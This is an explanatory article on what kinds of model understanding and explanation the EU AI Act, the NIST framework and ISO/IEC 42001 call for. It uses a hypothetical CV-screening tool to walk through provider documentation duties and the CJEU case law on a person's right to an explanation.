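# What counts as understanding a model under the EU AI Act, the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001

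## What are these three documents, and what could "understanding a model" mean?

The EU AI Act is a law that binds companies across the European Union. The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation follows it. Organisations use these documents to decide how to build, check and use AI. All three contain requirements or recommendations about understanding, explaining or documenting AI systems, but none states outright that somebody must know how a model computes its outputs.

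A company that wants to comply therefore has to work out what kind of understanding each document calls for and what record would prove it.

### Three documents with different legal force

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. As an EU regulation, it applies directly in every member state, and authorities can fine companies that break it. The Act bans a few practices, places strict requirements on a longer list of risky uses, and leaves most other AI alone apart from some transparency rules. A separate chapter covers the large models that other companies build their products on.

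NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is voluntary, so nobody can fine a company for ignoring it. It is intended for any sector, any use and any size of organisation. It divides AI risk management into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, including "explainable and interpretable". NIST is now revising the framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, none of which concerns explainability.

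The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. It is a management-system standard, so it covers an organisation's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. A certificate attests to those arrangements. From it, a customer can learn that a software company has a process for evaluating its models, but much less about whether any one model is good.

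The certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act either. Only a harmonised standard, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, gives those who follow it a legal presumption that they meet the Act's corresponding requirements. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first one, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, in October 2026. The Commission has not yet requested any harmonised standards for general-purpose models, and points companies to a voluntary code of practice.

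### Who has duties under the AI Act, and from when

The Act divides duties by role. Suppose a software vendor builds a CV-screening tool on another company's large language model and sells it to a logistics firm, which uses it to hire a depot manager.

The vendor is the tool's provider. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as one that develops an AI system or model, or has somebody else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. So a company can have a provider's duties without training anything itself. The logistics firm is a deployer, an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work. The company behind the language model is also a provider, but of a general-purpose AI model, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which others can build into their own systems. Providers of the most capable of these models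 have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm specific to those models' capabilities.

The CV-screening tool is a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 6* sets out two ways for an AI system to qualify as high-risk. The first covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by existing EU product law, or is itself such a product, if the product must undergo a third-party assessment. In July 2026 the EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component". The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that AI serving only convenience or efficiency no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger people. The second covers stand-alone uses listed in an annex to the Act, including recruitment and credit scoring.

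A use on the list can still be exempt from the high-risk rules if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The European Commission's *Employment*, a set of worked examples, exempts software that organises incoming CVs into a searchable database. The rules do apply if the software scores and ranks those CVs, even where recruiters can override the ranking, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision.

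These are the dates that matter for providers and deployers:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in the listed stand-alone uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the last two dates. It postponed the high-risk duties, which had been due to begin on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone uses and a year later for products. Its preamble cites the late standards and delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements.

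A transitional rule in the same regulation could matter more to some companies than the postponement. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the requirements for it take effect, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If the vendor starts selling the CV-screening tool in 2026 and makes no significant changes to its design, the high-risk requirements may never apply to it. This exemption doesn't cover systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030.

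The European Commission can already enforce the rules for general-purpose models. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* lists its powers, which include requesting information, requesting access to a model to evaluate it, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these providers, spent the preceding year in technical discussions with them and still regards such discussions as its first tool. In December 2026, the company that trained the language model is already subject to these powers, while the vendor that built the CV-screening tool has about a year before the high-risk duties begin.

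### Why a network can be fully specified and still not understood

Most current AI systems, including language models, are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation. The input, such as the text of a CV, enters as a list of numbers. The first layer multiplies them by other numbers, called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple operation such as replacing negative totals with zero, and passes the results to the next layer, which does much the same. The intermediate results are called activations. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with the input.

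A network small enough to read in full shows where the difficulty comes from. Let it score job applicants on two facts: *x* is 1 for an applicant with a degree and 0 for one without, and *y* is 1 for an applicant with ten years' experience and 0 otherwise. It computes two activations and then a score:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x* + *y*)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x* + *y* − 1)

score = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

An applicant with neither qualification scores 0, and an applicant with exactly one scores 1. For an applicant with both, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so the score drops back to 0. People with both a degree and long experience therefore score lower than people with only one of them, as they might with a recruiter who worries about overqualified staff. No single number in the network represents overqualification, and the −2 can be interpreted only alongside the other numbers, so a reader has to work out the rule from how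 they combine.

That rule can also arise without anyone writing it. Training usually begins with random weights. A program compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs for a large set of examples, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. The developers choose the examples, the layout of the network and the measure of error, but the training procedure sets the weights. If the examples are an employer's past hiring decisions, and its recruiters used to pass over overqualified people, training can produce the rule above without anyone at the employer or the vendor intending or noticing it.

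A large language model has billions of weights. Anyone who has the file can look up each weight and, with the right software and hardware, rerun the calculation for a given input, which no one can do with a human recruiter's brain. But no one can find a rule such as "applicants with career gaps score lower" by reading through the weights. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives as one reason for regulating that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to judge whether someone was unfairly disadvantaged, for example in hiring.

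### Four things "understanding" can mean

One applicant for the logistics firm's depot manager job spent two years out of work caring for a parent. The tool gives her 41 out of 100 and labels her a low fit, and she does not get an interview. Four people might say they want to understand the system, and each would mean something different.

To interpret the output and use it properly, the recruiter needs to know that a score of 41 measures how well a CV matches this job description and does not predict how well the person would do the job. The recruiter also needs to know which CVs the tool handles badly (scanned documents, perhaps) and when to set the ranking aside. Someone who knows nothing about neural networks can learn all of this from a good manual and some training.

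The applicant wants to know why she was turned down. Her question is about one decision, and the answer has to make sense to someone who has never seen the tool. She might be told that the two-year gap lowered her score and that the recruiter read only the five highest-ranked CVs. An explanation like this can be clear and plausible but still wrong. If the real cause was that her CV had "supervisor" where the job description had "manager", telling her it was the gap leaves her worse off than telling her nothing, because she may try to fix the wrong thing.

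The vendor, as provider, wants to know what the tool can do and where it fails, including how often its ranking agrees with that of experienced recruiters, whether it makes more mistakes about women than about men, and what happens to CVs translated from another language. The vendor can't learn this from one applicant's case. It could, for example, take a thousand CVs, make a copy of each with a two-year gap inserted, and compare the scores. If the copies scored nine points lower on average, the vendor would know something important about the tool, but not how a gap lowers a score.

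A researcher at the company that trained the language model might want to know which internal computation produces the drop. Perhaps some activations track the total number of months in work, and a lower total reduces the score. Or perhaps the model treats the mention of caring as a sign that the applicant is a woman and lowers the score for that. Either computation could account for the nine points, but the repairs would differ. The legal consequences would also differ, because the second computation looks much more like direct sex discrimination.

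Understanding a model in one of these ways does not guarantee understanding it in any of the others. The vendor can have excellent test results and still be unable to tell the applicant why she scored 41. The researcher can trace a computation correctly without knowing how many applicants it affects. A company's claim that it understands its model may therefore be true in one of these four senses and false in the rest.

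### Behavioural and mechanistic evidence

The vendor's experiment with the altered CVs yields behavioural evidence, which comes from giving a model inputs and recording its outputs. Benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and red-teaming (deliberate attempts by testers to provoke failures) also yield behavioural evidence. Mechanistic evidence comes from the model's weights and activations, and concerns how the model computes its outputs.

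The small network above allows both. A tester can try all four possible applicants to get a complete record of its behaviour. Someone with access to the internals can instead hold *h*₂ at zero and run the network again. The applicant with both qualifications then scores 2 instead of 0, which shows that *h*₂ is the part that lowers that applicant's score.

With four possible inputs, the second method adds little. But a tool that took in forty yes-or-no facts would have more than a trillion possible inputs, and the number of possible free-text CVs has no practical limit. Testers can try only a sample, so their results support conclusions about applicants like those in the sample but can miss a failure that occurs only under an unusual combination of circumstances. Testers also have to think of the right test. The vendor could check whether the reason for a career gap matters by changing the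 reason and keeping the dates the same, but only once somebody suspects that it might.

Mechanistic evidence can, in principle, cover inputs that nobody has tried. For example, someone who knows what *h*₂ does can predict the next applicant's score. This works only if the account of the mechanism is correct and leaves out nothing important, which is easy to check with two activations and very hard with billions of weights. Mechanistic evidence also can't show how many real applicants have both a degree and ten years' experience, which requires data about applicants.

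Mechanistic evidence is also harder to get. The logistics firm can test the tool simply by using it, but mechanistic evidence requires the weights, and a vendor that reaches the language model over the internet, as many do, never holds them. The company with the duties of a high-risk provider may therefore be unable to examine most of the computation behind its own product. The Act's definitions favour evidence that such a company can get. They describe testing data as data for an independent evaluation that confirms a system's "expected performance", and define performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. A provider can show both without examining the model's internal computation.

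## What does the AI Act require people to understand about a high-risk system?

Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act contain the requirements for high-risk systems. Some of them concern what people have to know about a system, and they apply to different people. For the CV-screening tool, they come out roughly like this:

| Provision | Who has to understand | What they have to understand | Where the record is |
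|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | The deployer (the logistics firm) | What the tool's output means and how to use it properly | Instructions for use |
| Article 14 | The people who oversee the tool (the firm's recruiters) | What the tool can and can't do, and what a given output means | Instructions for use and technical documentation |
| Article 15 | The provider (the vendor), which then tells the deployer | How accurate, robust and secure the tool is | Test reports, and accuracy figures in the instructions |
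| Article 11 and Annex IV | Authorities and notified bodies | Whether the tool meets the requirements | Technical documentation |

The rejected applicant is missing from the table because a separate provision, Article 86, covers explanations to people affected by a decision.

The July 2026 amendments postponed these duties. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a guide to the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, also lists new prohibitions and a less strict duty to train staff in AI. It lists no change to the wording of Articles 13 to 15.

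### Article 13: what the deployer needs

Under Article 13(1), the provider must design a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The tool is therefore transparent enough if the logistics firm can read the scores correctly and use them as the vendor intended.

The next sentence of *Article 13*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires "an appropriate type and degree of transparency" to help providers and deployers meet their duties under the following part of the Act. A deployer's duties include following the instructions, assigning people to oversee the system, checking that the input data are relevant, monitoring the system and keeping its logs. None of these obviously requires an account of the model's weights. Monitoring comes closest, since a deployer can't spot a malfunction without knowing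 how the system normally operates.

Article 13(1) is still a duty about design, so a long manual can't make up for a badly designed output. Suppose the tool's scale shifted with every batch of applicants, so that a 41 in March meant the same as a 55 in June. Recruiters would compare the two numbers even with a warning in the manual, so the vendor would have to change the score.

Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain. Most of the list concerns performance: the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider has tested for, the circumstances that could reduce that accuracy or create risks, and, "when appropriate", performance for particular groups of people. Two items, both beginning with "where applicable", come closer to explanation. Point (b)(iv) covers the system's technical ability "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", and point (b)(vii) covers information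 that helps deployers interpret the output.

A vendor whose tool can highlight the phrases that raised or lowered a score must therefore describe that feature. If the tool has no such feature, the vendor has nothing to describe under point (b)(iv). That point does not clearly require the vendor to say that the feature is missing, but instructions that left this out would hardly be "complete", as Article 13(2) requires.

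Point (b)(vii) is odder because it makes conditional something that Article 13(1) requires of every high-risk system. The most likely explanation is that some outputs need no interpreting. When an AI safety component stops a machine because a hand is too close, everyone nearby understands the output, whereas a score of 41 needs some explanation.

Annex IV, which sets the contents of the technical documentation, goes a little further than Article 13(3)(d). The article requires a description of the technical measures already "put in place" to help deployers interpret outputs, while point 2(e) of the annex requires an assessment of the measures "needed". A vendor can decide that recruiters need no explanation tool, but it has to make that assessment and keep it on file. If recruiters could not interpret the scores properly without such a tool, Article 13(1) would require the vendor to build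 one or change the output.

### Article 14: what the overseer needs

Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires the provider to supply the system in such a way that the individuals overseeing it "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate", to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system and to monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance. They must also be enabled to "correctly interpret" its output and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output.

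The word "enabled" limits the vendor's responsibility. If the vendor supplies a good guide and a recruiter never opens it, the failure is mostly the logistics firm's. But the vendor must still make oversight possible, which the Commission treats as a condition of compliance, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*.

It is less clear how much "correctly interpret" requires. One recruiter takes the applicant's score of 41 to mean that her CV matches the job description poorly, which is correct. A colleague concludes from the score that she lacks management experience, but the tool marked her down for the two-year gap. A guide to the score scale would not prevent the colleague's mistake, but a feature that showed the true cause would. Adding one sentence to the guide might also be enough: "The score does not show which part of the CV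 produced it, so do not infer a reason from it." An overseer who knows that the cause of an output is unknown can still interpret the output correctly.

The rest of the clause supports the same reading. It requires providers to take account of "the interpretation tools and methods available", but introduces them with "for example" (Springlex, *Article 14 Human oversight*). This wording is weak support for a duty to supply such tools.

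Monitoring is a different problem, because a recruiter who reads CVs one at a time won't notice that career gaps lower scores by nine points on average. Knowing how the network computes a score wouldn't help much, but monthly figures comparing the scores of applicants with and without gaps would. If the vendor expects recruiters to catch such anomalies, it should supply those figures or at least a way to produce them.

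### Articles 15 and 11: what the provider has to measure and file

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and the provider must declare the accuracy levels in the instructions. It does not require anyone to explain why the system is accurate, so a provider can comply through tests alone if it can say what level is "appropriate".

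The Act gives no figure for that level. Schnurr (2025) proposes a minimum in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act*, a report from the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators and technology companies. The minimum is the average accuracy of people doing the same task, or of a conventional tool if one in common use is more accurate. The comparison should also include any established AI systems that already do the task. A system that met the benchmark could be presumed compliant. A system that fell short could stay on the market only if its provider showed that the benefits to society outweighed the risks.

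This proposal is hard to apply to recruitment, because nobody knows for certain which applicants deserved an interview. The vendor can measure how often the tool agrees with recruiters, but a tool that perfectly copied biased recruiters would score perfectly. For tasks with no accepted measure of accuracy, Schnurr suggests asking whether the system is accurate enough to avoid causing risks to its users or a subgroup of them. But in recruitment, the people at risk are mostly the applicants, who aren't the tool's users.

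Article 11 requires the provider to record all this in technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. The 2026 amendments simplify the paperwork for small and some mid-sized companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but their systems must still meet the same standard.

Four points of Annex IV matter most for understanding:

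- Point 2(b) covers the design, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", the main choices and assumptions, the objective that the provider set for the system, and "the relevance of the different parameters".
- Point 2(e) is the assessment of what overseers need, including help with interpreting outputs.
- Point 2(g) covers testing: the procedures, the data, the measures of accuracy and robustness, and any potentially discriminatory impacts.
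- Point 3 covers the system's "monitoring, functioning and control", in particular its limits, its accuracy for specific groups, and foreseeable sources of risk and discrimination.

Only point 2(g) of Annex IV specifies what form the evidence must take. The file must include the test logs, along with test reports dated and signed by the responsible people. Annex IV does not require a study of the model's weights or activations, though a vendor could include one.

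In point 2(b), "parameters" more plausibly refers to the inputs and settings that affect a result, such as the job description or a cut-off score, than to the model's weights, which is what the word means in machine learning. No provider could state the relevance of each of several billion weights, and the vendor here doesn't even have most of them, since it reaches the language model over the internet. A provider would do well to state in the file which meaning it has adopted.

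As of October 2026, the standards bodies had not published a harmonised standard on transparency, so providers could not follow one to shorten this work. If a provider has applied no harmonised standard, point 7 of Annex IV requires it to describe in detail what it did instead.

### Does anyone have to know how the model works?

The Act does not ban opaque models from high-risk uses. It is less clear whether a provider can meet the requirements if it can't explain how its model arrives at a score. On a permissive reading, it can comply if deployers and overseers are able to use the outputs properly. On a stricter reading, the Act's phrases "general logic" and "correctly interpret" require some account of the model's workings, so a provider without one has not complied.

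Recital 72, in the preamble, gives the most direct support for the demanding reading. It presents Article 13 as a response to the opacity and complexity of some AI systems, and calls for designs that let deployers understand "how the AI system works" as well as its strengths and limitations. The quoted phrase would be unnecessary if knowing the strengths and limitations were enough. However, the EU's Court of Justice treats recitals as an aid to interpretation with no binding force of their own, and Article 13 does not contain the phrase.

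The argument from "general logic" is the better one because that phrase is binding. The trained network is the procedure that scores applicants, so a vendor that describes only its training method has not explained how the scorer works. However, the phrase belongs to the "design specifications", alongside choices, assumptions and objectives, all of which people decide. A network picks up its rule in training without anyone deciding it, so it is hard to call that rule part of the design. The word "general" also suggests that an outline is enough.

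Article 15 also supports the permissive reading. It requires providers to guard against adversarial examples, which are inputs crafted to make a model fail, and against the poisoning of training data. These are typical weaknesses of models that learn their rules from data. If lawmakers had wanted to keep such models out of high-risk uses, they would have had little reason to specify how to secure them.

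Schnurr argues that information about a system's characteristics, capabilities and limitations can generally also satisfy the requirement on interpreting outputs. He would base the instructions on model cards, short standard documents that state what a model is for and how it performed in tests, and add an account of how the model fits into the larger system. Analysis of a particular field, such as recruitment, might still show a need for models simple enough to read, or for techniques that explain outputs after the fact.

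His main reason for caution is that a more interpretable model is usually less accurate, but that depends on the task. A four-row table could replace the small network that scored applicants on a degree and ten years' experience, with no loss of accuracy. Free-text CVs are harder to score, and a more interpretable model may be less accurate on them. Amazon, Microsoft and Booking.com were among the organisations that supported or contributed to the project, and companies like these benefit if model cards are enough. The report disclaims their influence, and its argument follows the wording of the Act closely enough that it does not depend on their backing.

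Panigutti and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through a 2023 case study of AI software that monitors students during exams. They showed how a provider could arrange transparency and human oversight even though the software's decisions were not interpretable in themselves. In *From Regulation to Interaction*, Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025) summarise that study and report interviews they conducted with eight experts in law, compliance and AI. They had approached fifty people, and the eight who took part all worked in Europe.

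The eight differed in emphasis more than they openly disagreed. Several complained that the Act is vague. One, who sells data and AI products, said it "does not specify what exactly counts as transparent or interpretable". They came closest to a dispute over accuracy. The head of an AI training company called the conflict between interpretability and accuracy "a fundamental trade-off", while a governance consultant thought hybrid methods could balance the two. As remedies, some stressed explicit standards for compliance, others rules fitted to each sector, and others more research into what users can follow. Three feared that companies would adopt superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules.

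These interviews are better evidence of how practitioners feel about the Act than of what it requires. Participants were told in the interview guide that Article 13 obliges providers to make a system's operation and outputs "explainable to relevant stakeholders". The article requires less, since it concerns deployers' ability to interpret and use an output. Participants who believed they had a general duty to explain would naturally find that the Act gives too little instruction on how to meet it.

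The Commission could settle some of this but seems not to have done so yet. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells notes that separate guidelines on the obligations of providers and deployers will follow. In late November, Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* on a draft template for deployers' fundamental rights assessments but mentioned no guidelines on the high-risk requirements. Courts haven't ruled on the question either, and the duties do not begin until December 2027.

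The permissive reading fits the binding text better, but even under it a provider needs more than a single accuracy figure. Overseers must be able to notice malfunctions, and the technical documentation must cover foreseeable sources of discrimination. To meet either requirement, the provider must know which changes to a CV affect the score, by how much and for which applicants. It can learn this by altering CVs and recording the scores, without examining the model's internals.

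Article 8(1), in Eduverse's *Requirements for high-risk AI systems*, requires providers to take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". In 2026, that protects a provider that can't trace a language model's computations. If reliable methods for tracing them became routine, an authority could reasonably ask why the provider had not used them.

### What the file for a CV-screening tool could say

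Suppose the vendor's tool works in two stages. The language model converts the CV and the job description into two lists of numbers. A smaller neural network, which the vendor trained on 60,000 past ratings by recruiters, turns those lists into a score from 0 to 100. The vendor then tested the tool on 2,000 other CVs. When the tool and a recruiter each judged which of two applicants was the better match, they agreed 79% of the time. Two recruiters agreed with each other 81% of the time. All of these figures are invented, but a file built on them might read as follows:

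| Annex IV point | What the file could say | What the vendor could list as not known |
|---|---|---|
| 2(b), general logic | The two stages above. Training rewarded agreement with recruiters' ratings, on the assumption that those ratings were sound. | The rule that the network learned |
| 2(b), relevance of parameters | Changing the job description moves scores a great deal. Changing the length of the CV hardly moves them. | The role of individual weights |
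| 2(e), help with interpretation | Recruiters need a guide to the scale and two hours' training. The vendor tried highlighting influential phrases but dropped the feature, because small rewordings of a CV changed the highlights. | Which phrases produced any one score |
| 2(g), testing | The agreement figures, results for women and men, and the test with altered CVs, in signed and dated reports | Results for groups with too few CVs in the test data |
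| 3, limits and risks | Scores for scanned CVs are unreliable. A two-year career gap lowers the score by nine points on average, which may disadvantage carers, most of whom are women. | How the network turns a gap into a lower score |

Under the permissive reading, the vendor can leave the learned rule as "not known", because the file still describes the tool's design and behaviour. An assessor who took the demanding reading would probably object to that entry first.

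Point 4 of Annex IV also requires the vendor to explain why its chosen measure of accuracy suits the system, so reporting the percentages alone is not enough. Under Schnurr's benchmark, the tool's 79% would put it slightly below the human level of 81%, if agreement between recruiters is a fair measure of human accuracy.

"Not known" is a much weaker answer when the vendor could have found out. Point 3 requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on which the provider intends the system to be used. According to Eduverse, the 2026 amendments inserted an article that permits the processing of sensitive data to detect bias, so not wanting to collect such data is a weak reason for having no results for disabled applicants. The vendor would do better to record how many CVs from disabled applicants it had, why they were too few, and when it expects to have more.

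A vendor can learn more about why a career gap lowers a score without looking inside the model. After finding the nine-point drop, it can keep the dates of the gap the same and change only the stated reason. Suppose gaps for travel lower the score by four points and gaps for caring lower it by fourteen. The vendor still doesn't know what happens inside the network, but it now has evidence of a discrimination risk that it must record and deal with. It could retrain the network on corrected ratings and run the same test again. "Cause not known" would be a fair entry in the file only after the vendor had tested different reasons for the gap, and only if the file also reported the fourteen-point drop.

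Another kind of gap is the vendor's limited knowledge of the language model. Point 2(a) requires the vendor to describe any pre-trained tools from other companies and how it used them, but the vendor never sees the model's weights or most of its training data. For those, it relies on the documentation that the Act requires the model's developer to give to companies building on the model. If the developer replaces the model that the vendor accesses over the internet, the signed test reports no longer describe the tool in use. The file should therefore name the model version that the vendor tested, and the vendor should repeat the tests when that version changes.

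A vendor is safer admitting that it doesn't know what to put in the empty entries than filling them with a reassuring claim it has never checked, such as "the model assesses relevant experience". The maximum fine for giving authorities misleading information is €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover.

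## What explanation is owed to a person affected by a decision?

The applicant who scored 41 will never see the vendor's technical documentation, but she can use two EU laws to ask why the logistics firm turned her down. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only to certain high-risk systems. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is older and broader, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has already ruled on what kind of explanation it requires.

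### Article 86 of the AI Act

The right to an explanation in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* covers decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system in one of the Act's listed stand-alone uses, such as recruitment. It does not cover critical infrastructure, which is also on that list, or high-risk products. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously, in a way "that they consider" harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. This wording suggests that the person need not prove harm before asking for an explanation.

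The deployer owes the explanation, so she would write to the logistics firm, not the vendor. The firm must explain what part the AI system played in reaching the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

The firm can explain the tool's role without knowing anything about neural networks. It might tell her that the tool ranked 180 applicants, that a recruiter read the top five CVs, and that hers came 62nd. The main elements of the decision are harder to identify. On a narrow reading, the main element was that her score was too low for anyone to read her CV, which is true but almost useless to her. A broader reading would include whatever lowered the score, and it fits better when the score determined the outcome, because an explanation that gives only the score is hardly "meaningful". If a recruiter had read her CV and rejected her for lack of night-shift experience, the main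 element would be the recruiter's reason.

The right to an explanation under Article 86 has two exceptions. EU or national law can restrict it for particular systems, and it applies only "to the extent" that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. Górski (2026) concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 therefore does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive already entitles consumers to an explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic. That conclusion may be slightly too broad, since "to the extent" leaves Article 86 in place for anything the directive omits.

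The date is a bigger obstacle for the applicant, who probably can't rely on Article 86 today. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the July amendments postponed three sections of Chapter III, while Article 86 is in Chapter IX. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general application date unchanged. But one of the postponed sections contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market also covers deployers such as the logistics firm, so if the vendor never redesigns its tool, she may never be able to rely on Article 86.

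### SCHUFA: when a score is itself a decision

The GDPR right is already available. In the version that the CJEU applied in 2025, Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. If such a decision is allowed because it is necessary for a contract or the person has consented, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Because of the word "solely", it seems that companies could avoid these rules simply by having an employee sign off on whatever the software recommends.

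The CJEU (2023) narrowed that way out in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its business customers made the actual decisions. The German court handling her case saw a gap in protection, because the agency would owe her no explanation for a decision it had not made, and the lender could not explain the score without information it did not have. The CJEU held that the score was itself an automated decision because it played a determining role in whether people got credit. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

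The score of 41 probably qualifies too, since it was the reason nobody at the logistics firm opened the applicant's CV. She would send her request to the controller, the GDPR's term for the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Here, that would usually be the firm.

SCHUFA also reduces what Article 86 adds, because the more decisions the CJEU treats as automated, the fewer depend on Article 86 alone for an explanation. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that the new right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. Article 86 matters most where a person takes a real part in the decision but relies on a high-risk system's output.

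### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the explanation must contain

The fullest ruling on what such an explanation must contain is the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a woman, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy enough.

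CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more, and lost in 2019. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" when calculating her score, but the court found that this did not let her understand the result. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then refused to act because it considered that the agency had done enough. The agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling, and she went to court.

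This time the Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert to decide what the agency had to disclose. The expert said it had to disclose at least the data about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court had good reason to want a check, because the information the agency gave CK, including a score, indicated very good credit, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month.

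The Vienna court asked the CJEU what "meaningful information about the logic involved" means. The judges compared translations of the GDPR, some of which stress that the information must be useful or relevant and others that it must be important, and treated these meanings as complementary. The Czech and Polish texts use words for "procedure" and "principles" where the English text has "logic". The judges also considered the purpose of the right, which is to let people contest automated decisions. People can't do that properly without knowing the reasons. The judges concluded that CK had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. It had to be concise, easy to understand and clear about which of her data the agency had used. The agency had to give this explanation even if the calculation was complex.

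Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible. For example, the formula for the two-qualification network described earlier, *h*₁ − 2*h*₂, is complete and exact once the two activations are defined. But an applicant with both a degree and ten years' experience would learn more from being told, in one sentence, that they would have scored higher with only one of the two.

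The CJEU similarly suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had proposed it for the GDPR in 2017. The CJEU offered it only as an example, and did not make counterfactuals compulsory or say that one would always be enough.

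The Vienna court had also asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify that the decision rested on the explanation. Under the CJEU's ruling, she was owed a true explanation, but not necessarily enough information to verify it. She could obtain the profile that the agency had sent to the phone company, and the agency had to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her. But the judges did not adopt the expert's list.

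Under the judgment, a company that considers some of the information a trade secret must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests in the particular case and decides how much the person may see. National law can't decide the outcome in advance, so the CJEU ruled out Austria's provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

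### How far the judgment can guide Article 86

The two rights overlap, but they have different wording and apply to different decisions:

| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including some scores that another company relies on heavily | Those a deployer takes on the basis of a listed high-risk system's output |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
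| What they must explain | The logic involved, and the significance and expected consequences for the person | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |
| Right to contest the decision | In Article 22(3), for decisions based on a contract or consent | None in the article itself |

The last row provides the best argument against applying the judgment directly. The CJEU based much of its reading on the right to contest a decision, and Article 86 contains no such right. Recital 171 partly fills the gap because it describes the explanation as a basis for people to exercise their rights. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, also argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant who suspects discrimination also has rights under equality law,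 which are hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision.

The ruling that a formula is not enough should easily carry over to Article 86, because that article requires explanations to be "clear and meaningful". The requirement that explanations be true should carry over too. The trade secrets procedure is less certain to apply, since the judges based it on the GDPR's own rules for balancing rights. The requirement to explain "procedure and principles" may not apply in full either, because Article 86 concerns the system's role, which could mean only its place in the firm's hiring process, not how it calculates a score.

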